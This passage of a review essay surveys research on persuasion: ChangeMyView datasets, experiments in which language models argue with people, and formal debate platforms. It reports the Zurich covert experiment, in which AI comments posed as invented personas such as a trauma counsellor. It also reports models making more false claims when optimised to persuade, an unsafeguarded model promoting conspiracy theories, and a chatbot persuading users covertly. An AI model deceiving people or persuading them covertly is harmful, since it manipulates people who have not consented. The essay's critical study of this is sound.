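| Shared ideology | 65.4% | 80.4% |
| The debaters' language | 65.4% | 59.6% |
| Ideology and language | 66.4% | 81.8% |

Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. The points awarded in political debates clearly support this, since voters overwhelmingly favoured the debater who shared their ideology. But among voters who changed their position on religion, language was as good a predictor as shared belief. These two results differ in both subject and outcome measure, so we can't tell which difference matters. Many people may use points to reward their own side, which would make points a poor measure of persuasion.

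The comparison for political debates was also uneven, because a program given only a debate's wording must make the same prediction for every voter, and so could not have scored above 75.4%. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, and some may have known whom they agreed with before reading the debate. Shared ideology might also influence votes through the arguments themselves, as in Bench-Capon's theory, if debaters appeal to values that like-minded voters rank highly.

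### Evidence, experience and argument structure

In *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020) asked whether how a debater builds a case helps predict which side readers find more convincing. They used 2,606 Debate.org debates won by at least two votes. A program classified each sentence as a fact, a value judgement, a policy proposal, personal testimony or a reference, and marked which sentences support others.

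Adding this information raised prediction accuracy from 75.3% to 77.3%, or about 52 more debates predicted correctly. The more convincing side used more personal testimony and more often backed its value judgements with facts, while the less convincing side made more policy proposals.

The labels are unreliable, however. Only about 64% of them matched the judgement of at least one of two human annotators. In one debate, the program classified as testimony a sentence complaining that the opponent "has failed to address the issue at hand". Some of the apparent benefit of personal experience could therefore come from other kinds of statement. The program also records support between sentences but not attacks, so its results cannot show whether rebuttals work.

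A much larger collection has the same gap. *SAD* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 392,822 ChangeMyView dialogues from 2016 to 2020 and labels the strategies in each comment as statement, question, causal explanation, example or analogy. Statements and questions are most common early in a dialogue. Causal explanations and examples become steadily more common in the middle, and people tend to combine several strategies near the end.

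These patterns describe how people argue but don't show what persuades them. Liu and colleagues trained their measure of persuasiveness on the number of likes a comment received, but a bystander who already agrees can like a comment that doesn't persuade the poster. They also cut each dialogue off at the first comment of fewer than ten words. This removes brief concessions, such as "Fair point, I was wrong", which are the evidence a study of persuasion needs.

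### Why these records cannot isolate the effect of a reply

People who post on ChangeMyView ask others to challenge their views, so a reply that persuades them may not persuade a smoker whose doctor brings up smoking unasked.

Challengers also choose which posts to answer and whether to stay on the forum. Tan and colleagues found that frequent challengers had higher success rates, but that their rates did not rise with experience. Perhaps people who argue well stay while others give up. Frequent challengers might also improve but move on to harder posts, which would hide the improvement.

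Posters decide whom to answer, which is the most serious problem for studying rebuttals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 100 open-minded posters and 100 stubborn ones. Open-minded posters reply to a challenger 80% of the time and award a delta 40% of the time, whether or not they reply first. Stubborn posters reply 20% of the time and award a delta 5% of the time.

| | Poster replies | Poster does not reply |
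|---|---|---|
| Open-minded posters | 80, with 32 deltas | 20, with 8 deltas |
| Stubborn posters | 20, with 1 delta | 80, with 4 deltas |
| Overall success rate | 33% | 12% |

Back-and-forth has no effect in this example, yet it appears to almost triple the chance of success. Real exchanges probably do have some effect, but the records alone can't show how much.

Deltas are also public, so posters may award them out of politeness or withhold them out of pride. In the discussion about teachers' pay, the poster gave another delta to a challenger who said that unequal pay would breed resentment between colleagues. The poster thanked the challenger for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which does not necessarily mean the poster gave up the view. A further comment rebutted the objection, arguing that teachers should not resent a colleague whose skills are harder to replace. In an argument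 graph, that rebuttal would reinstate the original view, but the delta still counts as a success for the challenger. No one asks posters later whether their new opinions lasted.

### The Zurich field test

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion on ChangeMyView by experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted comments written by language models under 1,061 posts. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from the poster's history. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

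For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. The researchers reported these results in *Can AI Change Your View?*:

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5–14% |
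| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

They concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users, and that the version with personal details outperformed 99% of them. But that version did barely better than the one that saw only the post, so the test gives no clear evidence that this kind of user model helps.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the AI versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI challengers. The AI comments usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post, and early comments tend to do better, although the researchers say adjusting for this did not change the result. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts.

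Some comments relied on invented personal experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Posters may have given deltas to these comments because they believed the stories, not because the arguments were better. Controlled experiments, such as those in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), are better evidence that AI can out-argue people.

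The forum's moderators made the test public in April 2025. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules banned AI comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the test "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers must inform participants of the risks even when these are low. Swissinfo reported that the guesses about posters' personal details also raised data protection concerns.

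The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first said the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then made formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university announced an investigation and stricter ethics reviews, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The group withdrew public access to its preliminary write-up, but Retraction Watch kept a copy.

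The researchers say that no user suspected their accounts of posting AI comments. If so, anyone who studies recent forum debates may be counting programs as people. This is unlikely in the discussions collected by Tan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, because of their age.

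## Experiments with language models that argue with people

Controlled experiments can randomly assign people to a human or an AI persuader, which the Zurich field test did not do. Participants rate a claim, exchange messages with a language model instructed to change their minds, and rate the claim again. The model writes a new reply to each message. A control group usually chats about something else, such as cats and dogs. To find out what the arguments contribute, researchers change what the model is allowed to say.

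Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested how persuasive OpenAI's GPT-4 was in debates on questions such as whether social media make people stupid. In an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which Tadepalli (2026) summarises in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. Researchers later used stronger models and studied more closely why people change their minds.

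### Persuasion without facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In their first study, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The average rating was 82. Each participant then had a conversation with GPT-4, in one of eight versions chosen at random, and rated the statement again right afterwards.

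| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| The model only informs, with facts and counterarguments | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| The model persuades without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| The model keeps its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
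| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Participants hear that the conversation is a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| The rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Participants rate the statement before explaining their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |

Belief fell by 11.62 points when the model only gave facts and counterarguments, but by 3.81 when it had to persuade without them. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimated that the version without facts lowered belief by about 7 points less than the standard one (95% interval about 3 to 11). No other version differed credibly from the standard conversation. But most versions had only about 130 participants, so the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points and could have missed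 a version that was a third less effective.

The first study had no control group. In the second, which used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a control chat about an unrelated topic. If answers drifted as much in the first study, drift would account for more than a third of its 3.81-point change.

In the version without facts, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It built as much rapport as in the standard conversation, so friendliness and fluent writing were not enough. In the facts-only version, it built much less rapport, but the effect was not detectably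 smaller.

The instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. People responded to counterarguments, but because the experiment compared arguing with hardly arguing at all, it did not test whether they responded more to good counterarguments than to mediocre ones.

Chatbots have also shifted voters' preferences in election experiments. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 percentage points or more in many of the experiments in two papers. In Canada and Poland, according to Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the models became far less persuasive when researchers stopped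 them from making factual claims.

### Answering a person's own reasons

When someone explains why they believe a conspiracy theory, their reasons form part of an argument graph, and a language model can attack those reasons directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model rate the strategies used in the opening reply of each conversation. Factual rebuttal of the participant's claims was associated with the largest falls in belief, at 4.9 points per standard deviation, followed by citing sources and experts, at 3.2. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These results don't show that the strategies caused the falls, because the researchers randomised the model's instructions and not the individual strategies.

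In the second study, 364 people received a single message tailored to their belief and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the persuasion therefore came from the first set of counterarguments. Replies to later objections seem to have added about a fifth of the effect, and possibly nothing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But the conversations averaged seven turns and contained much more text, so the advantage may come from length as much as from answering objections.

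The same experiments tested personalisation by giving some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Some also learned from personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Guesses about posters' personal details also made little difference in the Zurich test.

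A person's own reasons may still matter. Participants can state their reasons during the conversation, and a model without advance information can then answer them. Personal details may also be a poor guide to those reasons. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), which uses simulated people, gives an example of two people who both find camping exhausting. One remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking, so a better tent would help only the first.

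None of these experiments separates the effect of matching rebuttals to a person's reasons from the effect of good evidence in general. A direct test would pair people who believe the same theory for different reasons and give each the rebuttals the model wrote for the other. They would read as much evidence, written as fluently, as people who received the rebuttals written for them, so only the fit would differ.

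### The number of claims and their quality

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, are both techniques from political campaigning, and both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

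Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing quantity directly. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI model or a person, without being told which. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

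| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in percentage points | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

Of the participants who began on the opposite side, the AI converted 48% and the human groups converted 24% to 34%. Coaching did not close the gap in a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said instead. They improved by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

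Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

When the models had to be brief, their messages worked about as well as those of a well-prepared expert, even though they could still draw on the same large stock of arguments and choose the most suitable for each person. If that choice were the main source of their advantage, they should have kept some of it under the restriction. The advantage depended on how many arguments the AI could present to someone, not on how many it had available or on any clear superiority in the individual messages.

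The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, however. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards. The coached debaters were therefore as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. Either their claims were stronger, or they persuaded in ways that a count of claims does not capture, such as explaining how a fact relates to the issue. The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

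Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If persuasion depends on one convincing argument, quality still matters a great deal, but the persuader doesn't know in advance which argument will work. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being the decisive one for a given person. A persuader who makes 12 claims then succeeds 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% of the time, and one who makes 37 claims succeeds 53% of the time.

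Arguing against a conspiracy theory may take fewer claims than arguing about policy. In *Just the Facts*, instructing the model to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points, but the interval for the difference rules out a loss of more than 1.5. The comparison is rough, because the project that produced the 0.30 estimate counted claims differently and measured a different kind of opinion. Still, the difference is plausible, since a single fact can undermine a theory about how a building collapsed, while a question about taxes usually involves many separate considerations.

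A persuader can also try to select better replies instead of adding more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used over 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will move someone. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 drafts. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, whose drafts may have been too similar for selection to help much. Selection also slightly increased the number of claims the open-source models made, so their gain may not come purely from quality.

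### Belief after each message

Belief should change in a single jump if one argument is decisive, and in steps if arguments accumulate. Most experiments measure belief only at the beginning and end, so they cannot distinguish these patterns. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a claim, then rated it again after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial position.

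In one experiment, 84 people fell into two groups according to how their beliefs changed over time. Among 44 of them, belief barely moved, ending 0.04 closer to the model's side on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the other 40, it ended 0.44 closer. Most of that shift came early, and then their beliefs moved partway back and stabilized.

Some formal measures produce a similar path. Suppose that the participant's view starts at full strength and that the two sides take turns attacking each other's latest argument. After the model's first four messages, the measures give the view these values:

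| Measure | First message | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded semantics | out | out | out | out |
| h-categoriser | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DF-QuAD, all base scores 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Both numerical measures give a large initial fall, a partial recovery and then smaller changes, because the participant's replies weaken the model's earlier attacks. The update rule of Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg fits a different part of the findings. Under this rule, an objection lowers belief only in people who believe the objection, so the rule would separate people whose beliefs change a lot from people whose beliefs don't.

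These resemblances are weak evidence for the formulas. Moore and colleagues did not test whether people drifted back because they had thought of a reply, and a first reaction may fade without any counterargument. The method that produced the two groups divides any data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, so people may vary continuously instead of falling into two kinds. Asking for a rating after every message may also make people try to appear consistent. GPT-5's messages usually contain several arguments, so even a sudden jump does not show that a single argument was decisive.

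Moore and colleagues also built a simulated persuadee with a small network of related beliefs. The belief that short videos reduce attention span, for instance, affects the belief that social media make people stupid. Each argument in a message raises or lowers some of these beliefs. In a test against 76 people, this simulation was barely more accurate than a language model playing the persuadee, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. But it was much harder to fool than the language model, which could change its position when the persuader only repeated that the claim was false. A persuader trained against such a language model may therefore learn to repeat itself.

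### Persuasive claims that are false

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

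| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in percentage points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. An increase that small is a weak test. With the total number of claims held constant, more false claims were also not associated with more persuasion.

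Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

These arguments are "good" only in the sense that they persuade. In Prakken's terms they have rhetorical strength, but a case that depends on a false premise lacks logical strength. An argument graph does not automatically reveal a false premise, because a claim counts as accepted ("in") as long as nobody attacks it. Someone who meets 22 claims in a short conversation can't check them all, so a persuader can win formally and change that person's mind with a case that would fail if checked. Even a case made entirely of true claims may leave out facts that support the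 other side.

False claims matter more when the conclusion itself is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, at 4.11 on a five-point scale compared with 3.84 for the arguments against it.

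A later experiment with ordinary GPT-4o added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6. Inventing facts adds little to the case for a political opinion, which true facts can usually support, but far fewer true facts support a false theory. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully for the theories, which would explain part of the smaller increase.

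Rebuttals worked well here. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard arguments for a theory that the model had misled them, then used a second conversation to correct each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the reinstatement experiments, by contrast, a rebuttal only partly undid the effect of an objection. But the people in this study also learned that their source had deceived them, and the rebuttals could contain new evidence against the theory.

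### Trust in the source

People might change their minds because they think a computer is neutral or well informed, regardless of its arguments. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the model wanted to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments and found that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but belief fell by 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust. They also cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI.

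By contrast, *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than another participant. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote all the replies. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it.

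In an argument graph, this would mean that the persuader's arguments remain accepted because the other side never attacks them. The source would then affect persuasion by changing how much people object, even if they don't trust it more. But participants were randomized only by what they were led to believe about their partner, not by how much they argued, so the link from less arguing to more persuasion is less certain. The different comparison may explain the conflict with Boissin's result, since people might also hesitate to argue with an expert.

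### Covert arguments and lasting effects

In all these experiments, people agree to have a whole conversation about one subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a less artificial setting. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation.

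Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The experiment does not show that concealment makes an argument weaker, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up naturally, while the open conversation was devoted to it. People probably met far fewer arguments in the eight weeks of covert persuasion than in the open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that ordinary experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an open debate.

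How long an effect lasts varies widely. In the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, it had not declined substantially after two months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered about policies, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

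Changing what people do may also require different arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) in reporting that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. For their own test of behaviour, they therefore told the AI to explain concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

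## Language models under formal rules of argument

Researchers studying belief change rarely record who won the argument. To compare winning with persuading, they need debates under rules that determine a winner, as well as people's opinions of the same debaters. Robinson and colleagues collected both with PERSUASIO, a platform that applies Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogues to free text. They asked raters which speaker was more persuasive, which measures perceived persuasiveness rather than belief change.

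### Two rankings of the same debaters

Every debate was about how far the UK government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and each speaker had to argue from the left or the right. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model appeared in three set-ups:

- Base: one prompt contains the rules, both sides' commitments and the dialogue so far.
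- Multi-agent: separate prompts draft sentences for each kind of reply that the rules allow, and another prompt picks the most persuasive ones.
- Multi-agent with retrieval: the prompts also receive examples from an existing graph of political arguments, such as attacks when the model needs a rebuttal.

Of the 192 debates, 144 were between two models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between two students. A debater won if the other side conceded the debater's opening claim or retracted its own. A draw counted as half a win for each side.

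For perceived persuasiveness, 3,234 people compared pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. Robinson and colleagues turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Each ranking orders the debaters by the strengths that best fit the recorded wins.

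| Debater | Perceived rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, base | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent with retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, base | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, base | 9 | 12 |
| Student with the highest perceived rank | 10 | 20 |
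| Student with the highest formal rank | 15 | 1 |

The models took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness, but a student came first in the formal ranking. Agreement between the two rankings was moderate, at 0.410 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are rhetorically fluent but do much worse under formal rules, while humans show the opposite pattern.

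The ranks do not support the claim about humans. The models' average formal rank is 8.0, the students' is 13.9, and the bottom eight are all students. Robinson and colleagues write that humans hold six of the top ten formal places, but their table lists five. A few students did very well, but the models did better as a group in both rankings.

The rankings agree because of this gap between the groups. Within each group, raters' opinions gave almost no indication of who won. Among the students, the rank correlation between perceived and formal persuasiveness is 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the model set-ups it is −0.37, but nine set-ups are too few to distinguish this from zero.

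Winning and sounding persuasive may be different skills, or the formal ranking may be mostly noise. Each debater's perceived rank depends on 882 judgements, but the students averaged fewer than five debates each. Only 36 debates connect the students to the models, and none of them involved Mistral Medium. Robinson and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that small changes in the results could reorder the list. The raters also saw only four turns of a debate, while the formal result depends on all of it.

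### Winning or refusing to concede

PERSUASIO has no referee. Each model judges whether it has conceded or retracted its own opening claim, so a model that never concedes cannot lose. The formal ranking may therefore partly measure how readily each model concedes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one debater never concedes and 20% of its opponents do. If a draw counts as half a win, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 per debate. A second debater has better arguments, and 40% of its opponents concede, but it concedes in 30% of its debates. It scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 and ranks lower. Robinson and colleagues do not report how many debates ended in a draw, so we cannot tell how much refusing to concede affected their results.

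The students' results depended on GPT-4o, which sorted their sentences into Prakken's six moves. On a test of 60 sentences, its F1 score, which combines missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.6. Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question", neither of which can end a debate. But even without those two moves, the score was only about 0.75, so GPT-4o may also have missed some concessions or labelled other moves as concessions.

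An independent adjudicator could settle this by applying the same standard to every transcript. It would record which objections went unanswered and use Prakken's labelling rule to work out whether each opening claim was in or out. If the same student still came first and the retrieval set-ups of GPT-4o and Grok 3 still did badly, the difference between the rankings would reflect the arguments. Otherwise, it would mostly reflect how readily each debater gave in.

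Even with a better referee, the evidence would be limited by the single topic and the small number of debates. The models are also several generations old by late 2026. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a language model against human experts in Oxford-style debates and found that it argued strongly, which makes it less likely that language models are generally weak at arguing.

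### Debating without grasping the structure

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether models that can sustain a debate also understand its structure. They collected 51 debates. A person argued with ChatGPT in ten of them and with GPT-4 Turbo in another 28, where the model was instructed to follow dialogue rules derived from Mackenzie's 1979 system. The other 13 were between two models.

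At first, the rule-following model sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made, a tactic that "why" moves always allow. The researchers had to limit its questions and add rules for conceding. In the final version, people conceded in 10 of the 28 debates, but only 11% said they had changed their minds, so most concessions were formal defeats without a change of belief.

It is unclear whether the rules made the model harder to beat, because de Wynter and Yuan report conflicting figures. In one passage, they write that independent annotators named the human as winner in 44% of debates against the rule-following model and 30% of those against ChatGPT. In another, the figures are 29% and 50%.

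Five professional annotators then examined each argument. They judged, for example, whether it had supporting reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had addressed the counterarguments. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.86 out of 1 for agreement. Four language models did the same task, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the criterion. The models' choice of winner matched their own scores for the arguments only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for humans.

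De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue convincingly without knowing what it is talking about. But to avoid bias, they used different models for debating and labelling. GPT-4 Turbo did much of the debating, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the labelling. The study therefore doesn't show that any single model could debate convincingly but label poorly. Some of the poor labelling scores may also have causes other than a lack of understanding, since the models often overused one label and two of them often didn't follow the required format.

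### Recovering a graph from plain text

A model that judges a debate has to work out which arguments attack or support which others. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tests this on debates whose argument graphs people had already drawn, three from the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 from Debatepedia. The researchers removed the attack and support links, gave four models the arguments as a numbered list, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They then compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, a gradual semantics, computes from the full graph.

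| Average rank correlation with QuAD | Debatepedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three examples with step-by-step reasoning | 0.46 | 0.35 |

With the best prompt, the models also recovered the arrows fairly well (F1 score of 0.71) in the Debatepedia debates, which average 13 arguments. In the first act of the play, which has 39 arguments, the F1 score was 0.45. Shuffling the list of arguments without changing the graph lowered the correlation for Llama 3 from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had evidently used the order of speaking to infer who was answering whom.

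A model can reason well and still have a low correlation with QuAD. The researchers gave every argument the same base score, so QuAD ranks a silly argument as highly as a sensible one in the same position. A model that ranked the sensible argument higher would get a lower correlation. The four models date from 2024, and the largest Llama model tested did better than the smaller ones, so current models may well do better still.

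*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that larger language models can approximate individual human judgements of debate speeches in some respects, but that their overall judging behaviour differs substantially from people's.

### Ranking arguments from pairs of attacks

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, give the model a smaller task. For every pair of arguments, it scores how strongly one attacks the other, and a fixed formula then produces the ranking. The formula extends the h-categoriser by adding a reward for being defended:

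strength of X = (1 + β × total strength of X's defenders) / (1 + α × total strength of X's attackers)

Each defender and attacker also has a weight for how strongly it defends or attacks X. In the main experiments, α is 1 and β is 0.6. If every attack in the smoking chain has full weight, the yoga argument has strength 1, the anxiety objection has 0.5, and the advice to join has (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.07. Without the yoga argument, the advice would have a strength of 0.5.

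The advice is therefore stronger after an objection has been raised and answered than if nobody had objected, which violates Void Precedence. Rahwan and colleagues found a different pattern in human readers, whose confidence recovered only partly once the objection was answered.

Misra and colleagues tested GRASP on 300 debates written by language models, with six other models as judges. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.34 in one type of debate and 0.31 in the other. With GRASP, the averages were 0.62 and 0.63. In a debate about police searches, five judges placed one argument anywhere from 5th to 20th when they ranked it directly. With GRASP, five of the six placed it first and the other placed it second.

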